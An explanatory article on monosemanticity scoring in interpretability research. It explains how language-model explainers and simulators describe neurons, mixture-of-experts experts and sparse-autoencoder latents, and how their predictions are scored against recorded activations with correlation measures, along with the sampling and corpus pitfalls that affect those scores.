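# Monosemanticity scoring of neurons and experts: how simulated explanations are judged against real activations

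## What it means for a neuron or an expert to be monosemantic

Monosemanticity scoring is a family of automated methods for measuring whether a part of a neural network responds to one coherent thing. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks. In the usual test, one language model describes what the part responds to, and another predicts from that description alone when the part will be active. Researchers then compare the prediction with the recorded activity. The reasoning is that if a part has one coherent role, a short description should be enough to predict its behaviour. Researchers use "monosemantic" in several ways, so how well a good score supports the label depends on which meaning they intend.

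### Neurons, experts and SAE latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. At each position in the text it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds an update to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which the components of the model exchange information. A layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately and computes

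update = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the incoming vector, the W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned constants, and σ is a simple non-linear function. In the original design σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate list σ(W₁h + b₁). Its activation is the value of that coordinate on one token, so a text of 200 tokens yields 200 activations per neuron. Neurons are worth examining individually because σ acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single coordinates. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore typically reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way.

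Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models split the feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, the experts. For each token a further small network, the router, scores the experts, and the model runs only the few that it selects from those scores. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output of such a layer as

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the incoming vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the router's weight for that expert, which is zero if the router doesn't select it. Each expert has its own intermediate list and therefore its own neurons, from several hundred to many thousands depending on the model. Routing sparsity is the share of experts active per token, with a smaller share meaning sparser routing. The share is a quarter in Mixtral-8x7B and about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

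Researchers also score the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained separately from the model. An SAE rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary item is a latent, and its weight on a given token is its activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons this way, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Below, "unit" means a neuron, an SAE latent or an expert.

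### One thing or several

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Both are matters of degree.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give a good example of a monosemantic neuron. They took a neuron in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, that seemed to respond to JavaScript, and used it to filter a collection of functions in six programming languages. Keeping the functions with the highest activations recovered the JavaScript almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items found, and a perfect score is 1. Random selection scored 0.06. A second neuron that also fired on JavaScript text scored only 0.09, apparently because it responded to web-programming syntax in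 general.

Bricken and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron in a small language model. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts both produce large activations and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. Explanation scores don't test the second condition, because they measure only whether the unit responds.

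### Superposition

The main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually assumed to be a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more than n features, but they interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. Interference does less harm when features are sparse (rarely present), because they are seldom active together and the non-linear function can filter out small false signals.

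Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along each of its neighbours. If one of the five directions lies along the first axis, that coordinate increases in response to three different features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to make the general point that features cannot each have their own neuron when there are more features than neurons.

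Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still did not get cleanly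 interpretable neurons.

### Three properties under one name

The counterexample matters for reading the literature, because researchers apply the word "monosemantic" to at least three properties.

One is alignment: a neuron's activation tracks a single feature, so that the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

"Monosemantic" can also mean free of interference, which requires only that feature directions be perpendicular. This can hold even when every neuron is polysemantic. If feature A raises two neurons equally and feature B raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. A later layer can read off either feature without error, but the first neuron responds to both. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, draw this distinction and then, for brevity, use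 "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". Their finding that toy MoE models become more monosemantic as routing gets sparser is therefore about interference, and it doesn't establish whether anyone could say what a given neuron does.

The remaining property is describability, which means that the unit has one short, accurate description. Explanation scores measure this, and some researchers treat it as the whole of monosemanticity. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) study SAEs divided into several sub-networks. They asked the language model Llama-3 whether new passages fitted the concept suggested by the passages that most strongly activated a latent. They used Llama-3's accuracy as a measure of monosemanticity because they took a high score to indicate a single coherent concept. In a case study, they summarised by hand the five tokens that most activated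 each latent, and labelled the latent "polysemantic" if they found no common concept.

A neuron can be describable without being aligned, or the reverse. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. A neuron that perfectly tracked a concept with no such description would be aligned but would still score badly, because the explainer could not put the concept into words. Conversely, a loose enough description can cover largely unrelated features. Numerical measures that need no description add further variants of monosemanticity, several of which are listed in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026). *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) found one such measure and the coherence of labels to be "complementary but distinct notions".

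### What the word means for an expert

The term is more ambiguous for an expert than for a neuron, because an expert contains many neurons. Calling an expert monosemantic may mean that each of its neurons responds to one thing, that the tokens the router sends it form a coherent group, or that its total output serves one function.

Herbst and colleagues connect neuron and expert monosemanticity under the name "modular monosemanticity". If an expert consists mostly of single-concept neurons, and the router activates it only for a related family of tokens, then its combined output should amount to one higher-level task. This is reasonable to expect, but the premises don't guarantee it. Single-concept neurons in the same expert could have unrelated roles, and an expert that received only Korean text could still process verbs quite differently from place names.

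In trained models, an expert can have a coherent output without having coherent inputs. For OLMoE-1B-7B, an open MoE model, Herbst and colleagues measured which tokens the router sent to each expert and which tokens the expert's output made more likely, both relative to the average for the layer. In the late layers, the experts took in relatively general input, but their outputs were concentrated on narrow groups of vocabulary. One expert in another model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, is active on linking words such as "and" and "or" and promotes likely continuations of the phrase. Linking words occur in text on every subject, so the expert's inputs share no topic, but its output has one recognisable function.

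Chaudhari and colleagues define a specialised expert as one that receives the inputs in which certain features are present and represents those features with comparatively little interference. In their toy networks, with ten experts and 100 features, these two conditions were loosely correlated. Under ordinary random initialisation, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. Among the experts that represented exactly one feature cleanly, the router chose the expert 67% of the time when that feature was the only one present, compared with roughly 10% overall. What the router sends to an expert is therefore decent evidence of what the expert represents, but it doesn't replace examining the expert's representations directly.

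### Dependence on the text and on how finely concepts are cut

Even with one property fixed, whether a unit looks monosemantic can depend on the text used to examine it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that some neurons in BERT, an early language model, seemed to encode a single simple concept in one dataset but a different concept in another. A neuron that responds to both legal citations and chess notation, for instance, would look monosemantic in any collection of text without chess notation.

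The share of neurons judged monosemantic also depends on the number of examples. For each neuron they tested in a vision model, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the images that activated it most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As they raised the number of images from 2 to 50, the share judged monosemantic fell, and it began to level off at around 20 images. The gap between the two groups of neurons they were comparing stayed stable, which suggests that comparisons under matched conditions are more reliable than absolute percentages.

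Whether a unit counts as monosemantic also depends on how finely the concepts are divided. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concepts are classes such as "mammals" but polysemantic if they are species. A similar problem arises in language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular word and found that 67.3% of them did not distinguish between the word's senses, while only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A neuron that fires on "bank" in both the river and the financial sense responds to one word with two meanings. Polysemanticity metrics tend to flag such neurons, even though a single description, "the word *bank*", fits this one.

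For these reasons, Dravid and colleagues don't give monosemanticity a fixed formal definition. They treat their measurements as proxies suitable for comparing populations of neurons. Xu and colleagues equate the score with the property, which makes their definition depend on the choice of text, judge and level of detail. The more cautious reading is easier to defend. A score can support the claim that one group of units is easier to describe than another under the same conditions, but a claim that a particular neuron is monosemantic needs to state the conditions under which it was scored.

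### The procedure in outline

The explanation scores share four steps. First, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the unit's activation on each token. Second, they give some of the passages on which the unit was active to an explainer, a language model that writes a short description of what the unit responds to. Third, another language model receives the description and a set of passages without their activations. It acts either as a simulator, which estimates the unit's activation on every token, or as a scorer, which judges whether a passage, or a marked token within one, fits the description. Fourth, the researchers compare these predictions with the recorded activations, using a correlation for the simulator and a measure of correct answers for the scorer.

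## Collecting activations and writing an explanation

Researchers can observe a unit only on the text they run through the model, so they start by choosing that text. They then choose which passages to show the explainer and which to keep for testing the explanation. Each choice can make the same unit look more or less coherent.

### Text and windows

For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran the language model Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, an open training corpus, in windows of 256 tokens. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents, an average of 30% per layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. On The Pile, a mixed corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, even with the short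 windows. A latent that seems dead in one sample may therefore fire on longer windows or different text.

The text should also resemble what the model normally receives. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, studied a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they combined a large collection of chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. They put the model's standard chat opening before each web passage so the model would treat the passage as a user's message. Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, and Choi and colleagues collected examples for each sign separately. One neuron's activations were most negative on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest and most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

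The explainer usually sees shorter excerpts. Paulo and colleagues showed it 32 tokens at a time, which keeps costs low but will miss latents that depend on longer contexts. Excerpt length also affects scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used a commercial model called Jev as the simulator and found that scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token windows than on 64-token ones. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of SAE latents, stores 17-token windows for one widely used SAE, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the activation peaks on the middle token. A predictor could exploit this pattern without using the description, so Chen cuts each window at a random distance from the peak.

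Researchers also need to hold back some text for scoring. If the test reused the explainer's passages, a description that merely listed their phrases could score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for explanation and evaluation, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Choi and colleagues split their data into three equal parts because they also needed text for choosing among candidate descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that pipeline choices such as the corpus and sample together account for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design does.

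### The beginning-of-sequence token

Omitting the beginning-of-sequence token can make recorded activations inaccurate. Many pipelines put this special token at the start of each window. Chen recomputed the activations of an SAE on GPT-2 small for passages stored on Neuronpedia. The median per-latent correlation between the recomputed and stored activations was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it.

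The cause is that the model produces an abnormally large vector at the first position, whatever token is there. If the special token is missing, the first real token gets this vector. In Chen's data, the vector's length was 29.4 times the median for the other tokens, and it accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. The pipeline would still run without visible errors, but much of the activity shown to the explainer would reflect where the window began.

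Even when the token is included in the model's input, its own activations may not be useful. Paulo and colleagues discarded them when explaining the Gemma latents, because those SAEs had not been trained on that position.

### Choosing the passages

A unit may fire on thousands of passages, but the explainer reads only a few dozen, usually those with the highest activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the explain-and-simulate procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and found that top-activating passages gave better explanations than random ones.

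Top passages don't show what the unit does at lower strength. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given a latent's strongest examples wrote about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description raised accuracy from 74% to 93% in detection, where a scorer judges whether a passage activates the latent, and from 80% to 95% in fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones. The latent apparently responds to a string of letters rather than the concept suggested by the top examples.

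A better-known case is the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name comes from the latent's strongest examples, and that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the latent is active. A test using only the top passages would miss this. In work on vision models, *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, likewise criticises crowdsourced evaluations for typically judging only the highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

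Random text, by contrast, rarely activates the unit. Paulo and colleagues report that most SAE latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about once in thirty windows of 32 tokens, so a small random test may contain no activity to predict.

Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mixture of top and random passages, called top-and-random. Choi and colleagues used the 20 highest-activating passages and five random ones. The random passages penalise overly broad descriptions, since a simulator that predicts activity everywhere will be wrong on them. This scheme still leaves out moderate activations, and its inactive passages are usually too easy. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but random passages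 seldom contain "stop", so they are unlikely to expose the error.

Closer negative examples address that weakness. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* selects inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction activates.

To cover moderate activations, researchers can sort the activating passages by strength, divide them into tenths and draw equally from each. Paulo and colleagues used the same balanced test to compare descriptions written from such a sample, from random activating passages and from top passages. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 for equal draws, 0.76 for random activating passages and 0.73 for top passages, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. The first two scores are close because each tenth holds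 the same number of passages, so a random draw also takes about equally from each.

Drawing equally from each tenth of the activation range can hide a clear pattern among the strongest activations. With 40 examples, only four come from the strongest tenth, and the explainer may learn little from the weak ones. For one latent, the top passages led to a description of food and leftovers that was 89% accurate on both tests. Passages from the whole range led to a vague description of prepositions, articles and words of possession that was 54% and 57% accurate, barely above chance. Sampling the whole range works better on average, but no scheme is best for every latent.

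### How one corpus can suggest a false concept

Sampling across the activation range doesn't help if the corpus is too narrow, because a neuron's apparent concept can change from one dataset to another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared top-activating sentences across four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Neuron 221 had a different apparent meaning in each of three corpora.

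Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrow slices of possible English that common corpora cover. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together in the embedding space, so the few that lie farthest along any axis are likely to resemble one another, even if the axis has no simple meaning. A different corpus puts a different cluster at the far end. The same effect appears for linear combinations of neurons, so replacing neurons with other directions is not enough to avoid it.

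If the held-out text comes from the same corpus, a description that is right about that corpus can pass the test and still be wrong about the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing on several datasets.

A single varied corpus can partly substitute for several separate ones. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the Pile reduces the risk of the illusion because it combines many smaller datasets, and checks how many of them contribute to each set of top passages. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Counting the source datasets is easy, but it can't reveal a meaning that is absent from the whole corpus.

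### What the explainer sees and returns

In OpenAI's original procedure, GPT-4 (the explainer) described the neurons of GPT-2 XL (the subject). According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), OpenAI ran 50,000 sequences through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 received each sequence as a list of tokens paired with their activations, rescaled from 0 to 10, and returned a short description of the neuron. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons.

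Later prompts keep the text readable. Choi and colleagues replaced the list with ordinary text in which brackets mark the strongly activating tokens, and found that this improved simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues also mark the active tokens, and put the activation strengths after the passage. A worked example in their prompt pairs text containing "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" with the explanation "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

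Their prompt also tells the explainer to be concise, ignore uninformative examples and not list several interpretations. These instructions suit a monosemantic latent, but for a polysemantic one they encourage the explainer to omit a meaning or find a phrase vague enough to cover everything. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* identifies both faults in existing methods and proposes descriptions made of separate components. *NeuronScope* (2026) has a language model split a neuron's description into one sentence per distinct meaning before refining it.

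Other changes to the explainer had modest effects in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and using 60 gave no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made almost no difference. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70, while those by the 70B version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored 0.75 or 0.76.

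### Revising and selecting descriptions

So far, the description is based on passages that happen to be in the corpus. Bills and colleagues added a revision step. GPT-4 proposes counterexamples to its description, the subject model processes them, and GPT-4 revises the description using the resulting activations. OpenAI reports that this raised scores. For example, if a latent is described as "the word *stop*" but activates only when "don't" or "won't" comes before the word, "the bus stop" would be a useful counterexample because the latent should not activate on it.

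Choi and colleagues used best-of-k selection. The explainer writes k descriptions from varying sets of 10 to 20 top passages, and a simulator scores each on held-out text. They kept the highest-scoring description. For one neuron, four of five candidates mentioned things such as technical terms and words about reliability, and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86, so with only one attempt this neuron could easily have seemed impossible to describe.

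Choi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it to produce the selected ones directly. With 50 samples, the fine-tuned explainer did as well as the original would with about 150. They used it to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 per neuron.

On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the automated method, because it had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert averaged three, and because the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary prompted simulator, the gap was smaller, at 0.38 against 0.34. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator may give higher scores to wording that people find less interpretable, and that their descriptions cover mainly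 the top activations. Selecting the best-scoring description also inflates its score slightly. Scores on fresh text differed by an average of 0.04 from those on the text used for selection.

Since late 2025, several systems have turned revision into a longer series of experiments. *SAGE* (2025) starts with several rival explanations of an SAE latent. For each one, a language model writes a test passage, reads the latent's real activation on it, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop, with three rounds of refinement by default. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips the initial scan of a large corpus and tests the latent on short pieces of text as needed. Its system scored 13.1 percentage points higher than *SAGE* on describing what activates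 a latent. Written test passages can go beyond a narrow corpus, which should reduce the risk of a BERT-style illusion, but they can still miss a second meaning if no explanation under test suggests it.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes the activating passages from the explainer's input. The method adds an SAE latent's dictionary direction to a language model's internal vectors while the model processes a fixed prompt, and fine-tunes the later layers to write the latent's description. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52% to 81% of latents, depending on the test set, when given directions from an early layer. The smallest, with 1 billion, agreed for as few as 4% when given directions from a late layer. But both the training descriptions and the reference descriptions came from top-activating passages, so the method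 can repeat the older procedure's errors, and agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct.

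## Simulating activations and computing the correlation score

Bills and colleagues designed the simulation score for neurons. It correlates a simulator's predictions with the recorded activations. Researchers have since applied it to SAE latents and image models, mostly by changing the simulator and keeping the correlation.

### From a description to a number for each token

Bills and colleagues rescale each unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so that units with very different ranges can be simulated on the same scale. Negative activations become 0, and the unit's largest activation becomes 10. The simulator's prompt contains a short explanation of this scale and a few examples, each with a description, a text and the activations on that text. It ends with the description being tested and a new text without activations.

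The simulator could simply write down a number for each token. Bills and colleagues instead make use of the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the point where a number belongs, they take the probabilities of "0" to "10", rescale them to add up to 1, and compute the expected value:

p = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 10·P(10)

If the simulator assigns "0" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "10" a probability of 0.1, the simulated activation is the expected value, 2.5. Using only the most likely value would give 0 and ignore the 0.4 probability that the unit is active.

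The simplest way to get these probabilities is to run the simulator once per token, which means 64 runs for a 64-token passage. The all-at-once prompt needs only one run. It lists every token of the passage with the word "unknown" where the activation would go. The simulator processes this list without generating any text, and researchers read its probabilities at the position just before each "unknown". This works because the activations in the prompt's examples also begin as "unknown" and switch to numbers partway through, so a number is always a plausible continuation. Researchers then discard the probability assigned to "unknown" and rescale the rest.

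Each estimate depends only on the text up to that token, because the simulator processes text from left to right. This suits units in models such as GPT-2, whose activations can't depend on later text either.

Both versions require access to the simulator's probabilities, which rules out most proprietary models, as Choi and colleagues note. Van der Ben and colleagues instead asked Gemini Flash, a commercial Google model, to write a list of numbers between 0 and 10. The model can write decimals such as 3.5, but a written number doesn't directly show the model's uncertainty.

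### The correlation

The score is the Pearson correlation between the recorded activations a and the simulated activations p:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here i runs over every token in every test passage, and ā and p̄ are the averages over those tokens. The numerator is large if the simulator's high estimates fall on tokens where the unit is unusually active. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the simulated and real activations lie exactly on an upward-sloping line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

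The simulator works on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas a neuron's recorded activations might go up to 3 or to 50. This difference in scale doesn't affect r, because multiplying every prediction by a positive number α and adding a constant β leaves r unchanged. Adding β also shifts the average prediction by β, so β cancels from each difference pᵢ − p̄. Each difference is multiplied by α, which cancels because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Bills and colleagues included a calibration step that fits a straight line from simulated to real activations, and Chen points out that it can't affect the score as long as the line slopes upward. A curved transformation, such as squaring every prediction, generally does change the score.

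Because the formula pools all the tokens, the score depends both on recognising which passages are active and on finding the right tokens within them. Some later work splits the correlation into these two parts. Pooling also avoids computing a separate correlation for each passage, which would be undefined whenever the simulator predicts 0 throughout the passage, as it should for most random text, because the denominator would be zero.

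The pooled score is also undefined if the simulator predicts the same number everywhere. Bricken and colleagues set the score to zero in such cases. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, leaves undefined scores out of its averages. This could inflate the averages if undefined scores were common, although for one type of SAE it affected at most one latent per dataset.

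### A worked example

Suppose a neuron responds to both chess moves and legal citations, but its description mentions only chess moves. The test set has two four-token texts, one on each subject.

| | Chess text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 8, 2 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |
| Simulated activations | 0, 0, 10, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the simulated ones 1.5. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 72 for the real activations and 86 for the simulated ones. The score is therefore 60 / √(72 × 86), or 0.76.

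If the neuron didn't respond to legal citations, the 6 would be 0, the real activations would average 1.25, and the score would be 69 / √(55.5 × 86), or 0.999. The extra meaning lowers the score to 0.76, which is still high by the standards of this literature, even though the neuron responds to the citation three-quarters as strongly as it does to the chess move and the description doesn't mention citations at all.

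Explained variance without rescaling is a stricter measure:

EV = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

It gives 1 − 40/72, or 0.44, for the neuron with two meanings, and 1 − 4/55.5, or 0.93, for the neuron with one. The second score is below 1 because the simulator predicted 10 where the real activation was 8, an error that barely affects the correlation. For the neuron with two meanings, missing the 6 adds another 36 to the squared error, which accounts for most of the loss in its score.

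Explained variance penalises the simulator for using the wrong scale, even though a verbal description usually contains no information about scale. If researchers first rescale the predictions to fit the real activations as closely as possible, explained variance equals r², which is 0.58 for the neuron with two meanings. Likewise, a simulation score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

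### OpenAI's results for GPT-2 XL

GPT-4 both explained and simulated the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of its 307,200 neurons, over 1,000 (roughly one in 300) scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The vast majority scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151. OpenAI's researchers did not find most of the well-explained neurons very interesting, and they found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

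Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the subject model got larger. OpenAI suggests that the method may do badly on larger models because their later layers are harder to explain. Retraining the subject model with a different activation function (the σ in its feed-forward layers) raised scores, so the architecture somewhat affects how easily neurons can be described.

Bills and colleagues compared the descriptions with a much simpler predictor, a lookup table, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The table stores a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. It ignores context, so a description has to beat it to show that it captures anything about context. The comparison also helps find neurons worth studying. If the table predicts a neuron badly, the neuron's activation must depend on the surrounding words.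 OpenAI credits Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, with using token baselines in this way to find neurons that respond to similes.

People wrote descriptions that scored higher than GPT-4's. They were also better at simulating activations, although the model simulators improved with size. Bills and colleagues confirmed that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This matters because a description could in principle help the simulator through wording that means little to a human reader. The correlation was a substitute for a more direct test that takes more compute, in which simulated activations replace the real ones inside the model.

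Neurons may have scored low because they were the wrong units to describe. Bills and colleagues investigated this by searching for better directions in the same activation space. They started with a random direction, generated a description of it and simulated its activations from that description. Then they held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the cycle with a new description. The adjustment is straightforward to compute because a direction's activation is a weighted sum of neuron activations, and the correlation changes smoothly with the weights.

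The directions found this way in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718 on a mixture of top and random passages, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of those neurons scored below 0.718.

This gap is expected under superposition, where features lie along directions other than the neurons' axes. However, the comparison is uneven because the procedure optimised the directions for the score, while the neurons were fixed. The later layers may also not use a direction that was chosen because it fits a description.

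### Comparing SAE latents with neurons

SAEs allow a fairer comparison because they find their directions without using any description. Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the latents and neurons of a small one-layer language model. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents. They excluded 168 that never fired and 292 that fired extremely rarely.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations. For each unit, it made predictions for 60 passages of nine tokens, or 540 tokens. Half of the passages came from across the unit's activation range, and Bricken and colleagues used weights to correct for this oversampling of active text. They chose this design because they thought OpenAI's mixture of top and random passages mainly tests whether the simulator can tell a sparse unit's large activations from zero.

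They also replaced the Pearson correlation with the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of numbers. Spearman correlation stays the same under any increasing transformation of the predictions, even a nonlinear one, and a few very large activations can't dominate it. Their scores are therefore not on the same scale as OpenAI's.

Claude predicted activations significantly better for latents than for neurons, and two further tests gave the same result. In one, Claude used the same descriptions to judge whether a unit makes a particular next token more likely. Half of the tokens were among those the unit promotes most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons.

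In the other test, one of the researchers rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. The 14-point rubric covered confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the unit's activations and effects. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so for a typical neuron the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Only one person did the rating, but the gap is very large, and Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any available metric. Higher activation ranges fitted the interpretations better than lower ones, so weak activations may be somewhat polysemantic.

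Another 2023 comparison, the online post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, shows how the choice of test passages can hide this kind of difference. It used GPT-4 as the explainer and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the simulator to study Pythia-70M, a very small open model. In a feed-forward layer, SAE latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods.

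In the residual stream, the latents outscored the stream's own coordinates when the test used only top passages or only random ones, but not when it combined the two. Some coordinates stay highly active throughout a passage, such as one made up largely of numbers. A description like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is then enough to separate the top passages from the random ones, even if it predicts none of the variation within a passage. Because the score pools all tokens, these coordinates did well on the combined test.

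### Trained and newer simulators

Simulation with a prompted model is expensive because the model has to be large enough to do the task from instructions alone, and the all-at-once prompt needs a separator and a placeholder for every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 latents over a single 4,096-token text would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only as a simulator. Its input is a description, such as "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines", and an ordinary text, such as "Submissions are due September 1st". It predicts an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token, instead of the next token. This removes the extra tokens and the examples from the prompt, and makes it possible to use a much smaller model. Scoring descriptions for all the subject model's neurons took 2,891 hours of GPU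 time and cost about $5,200.

A simulator trains best on accurate descriptions, but Choi and colleagues needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate, so they trained twice. They trained an initial simulator on about 2,100 neurons, pairing each passage with a description picked at random from the explainer's candidates. They then used it to select the best candidate for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those neurons and their selected descriptions.

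The most common scores in each layer were near or above 0.5, while in OpenAI's results for GPT-2 XL they were mostly near 0. The average fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline that OpenAI saw towards later layers is not universal. In several layers the scores formed two separate clusters.

Part of this improvement comes from the simulator, since the same descriptions scored much lower with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model prompted as in 2023. The subject model, the text and the selection of descriptions also changed, so the 2023 average of 0.151 isn't a suitable baseline.

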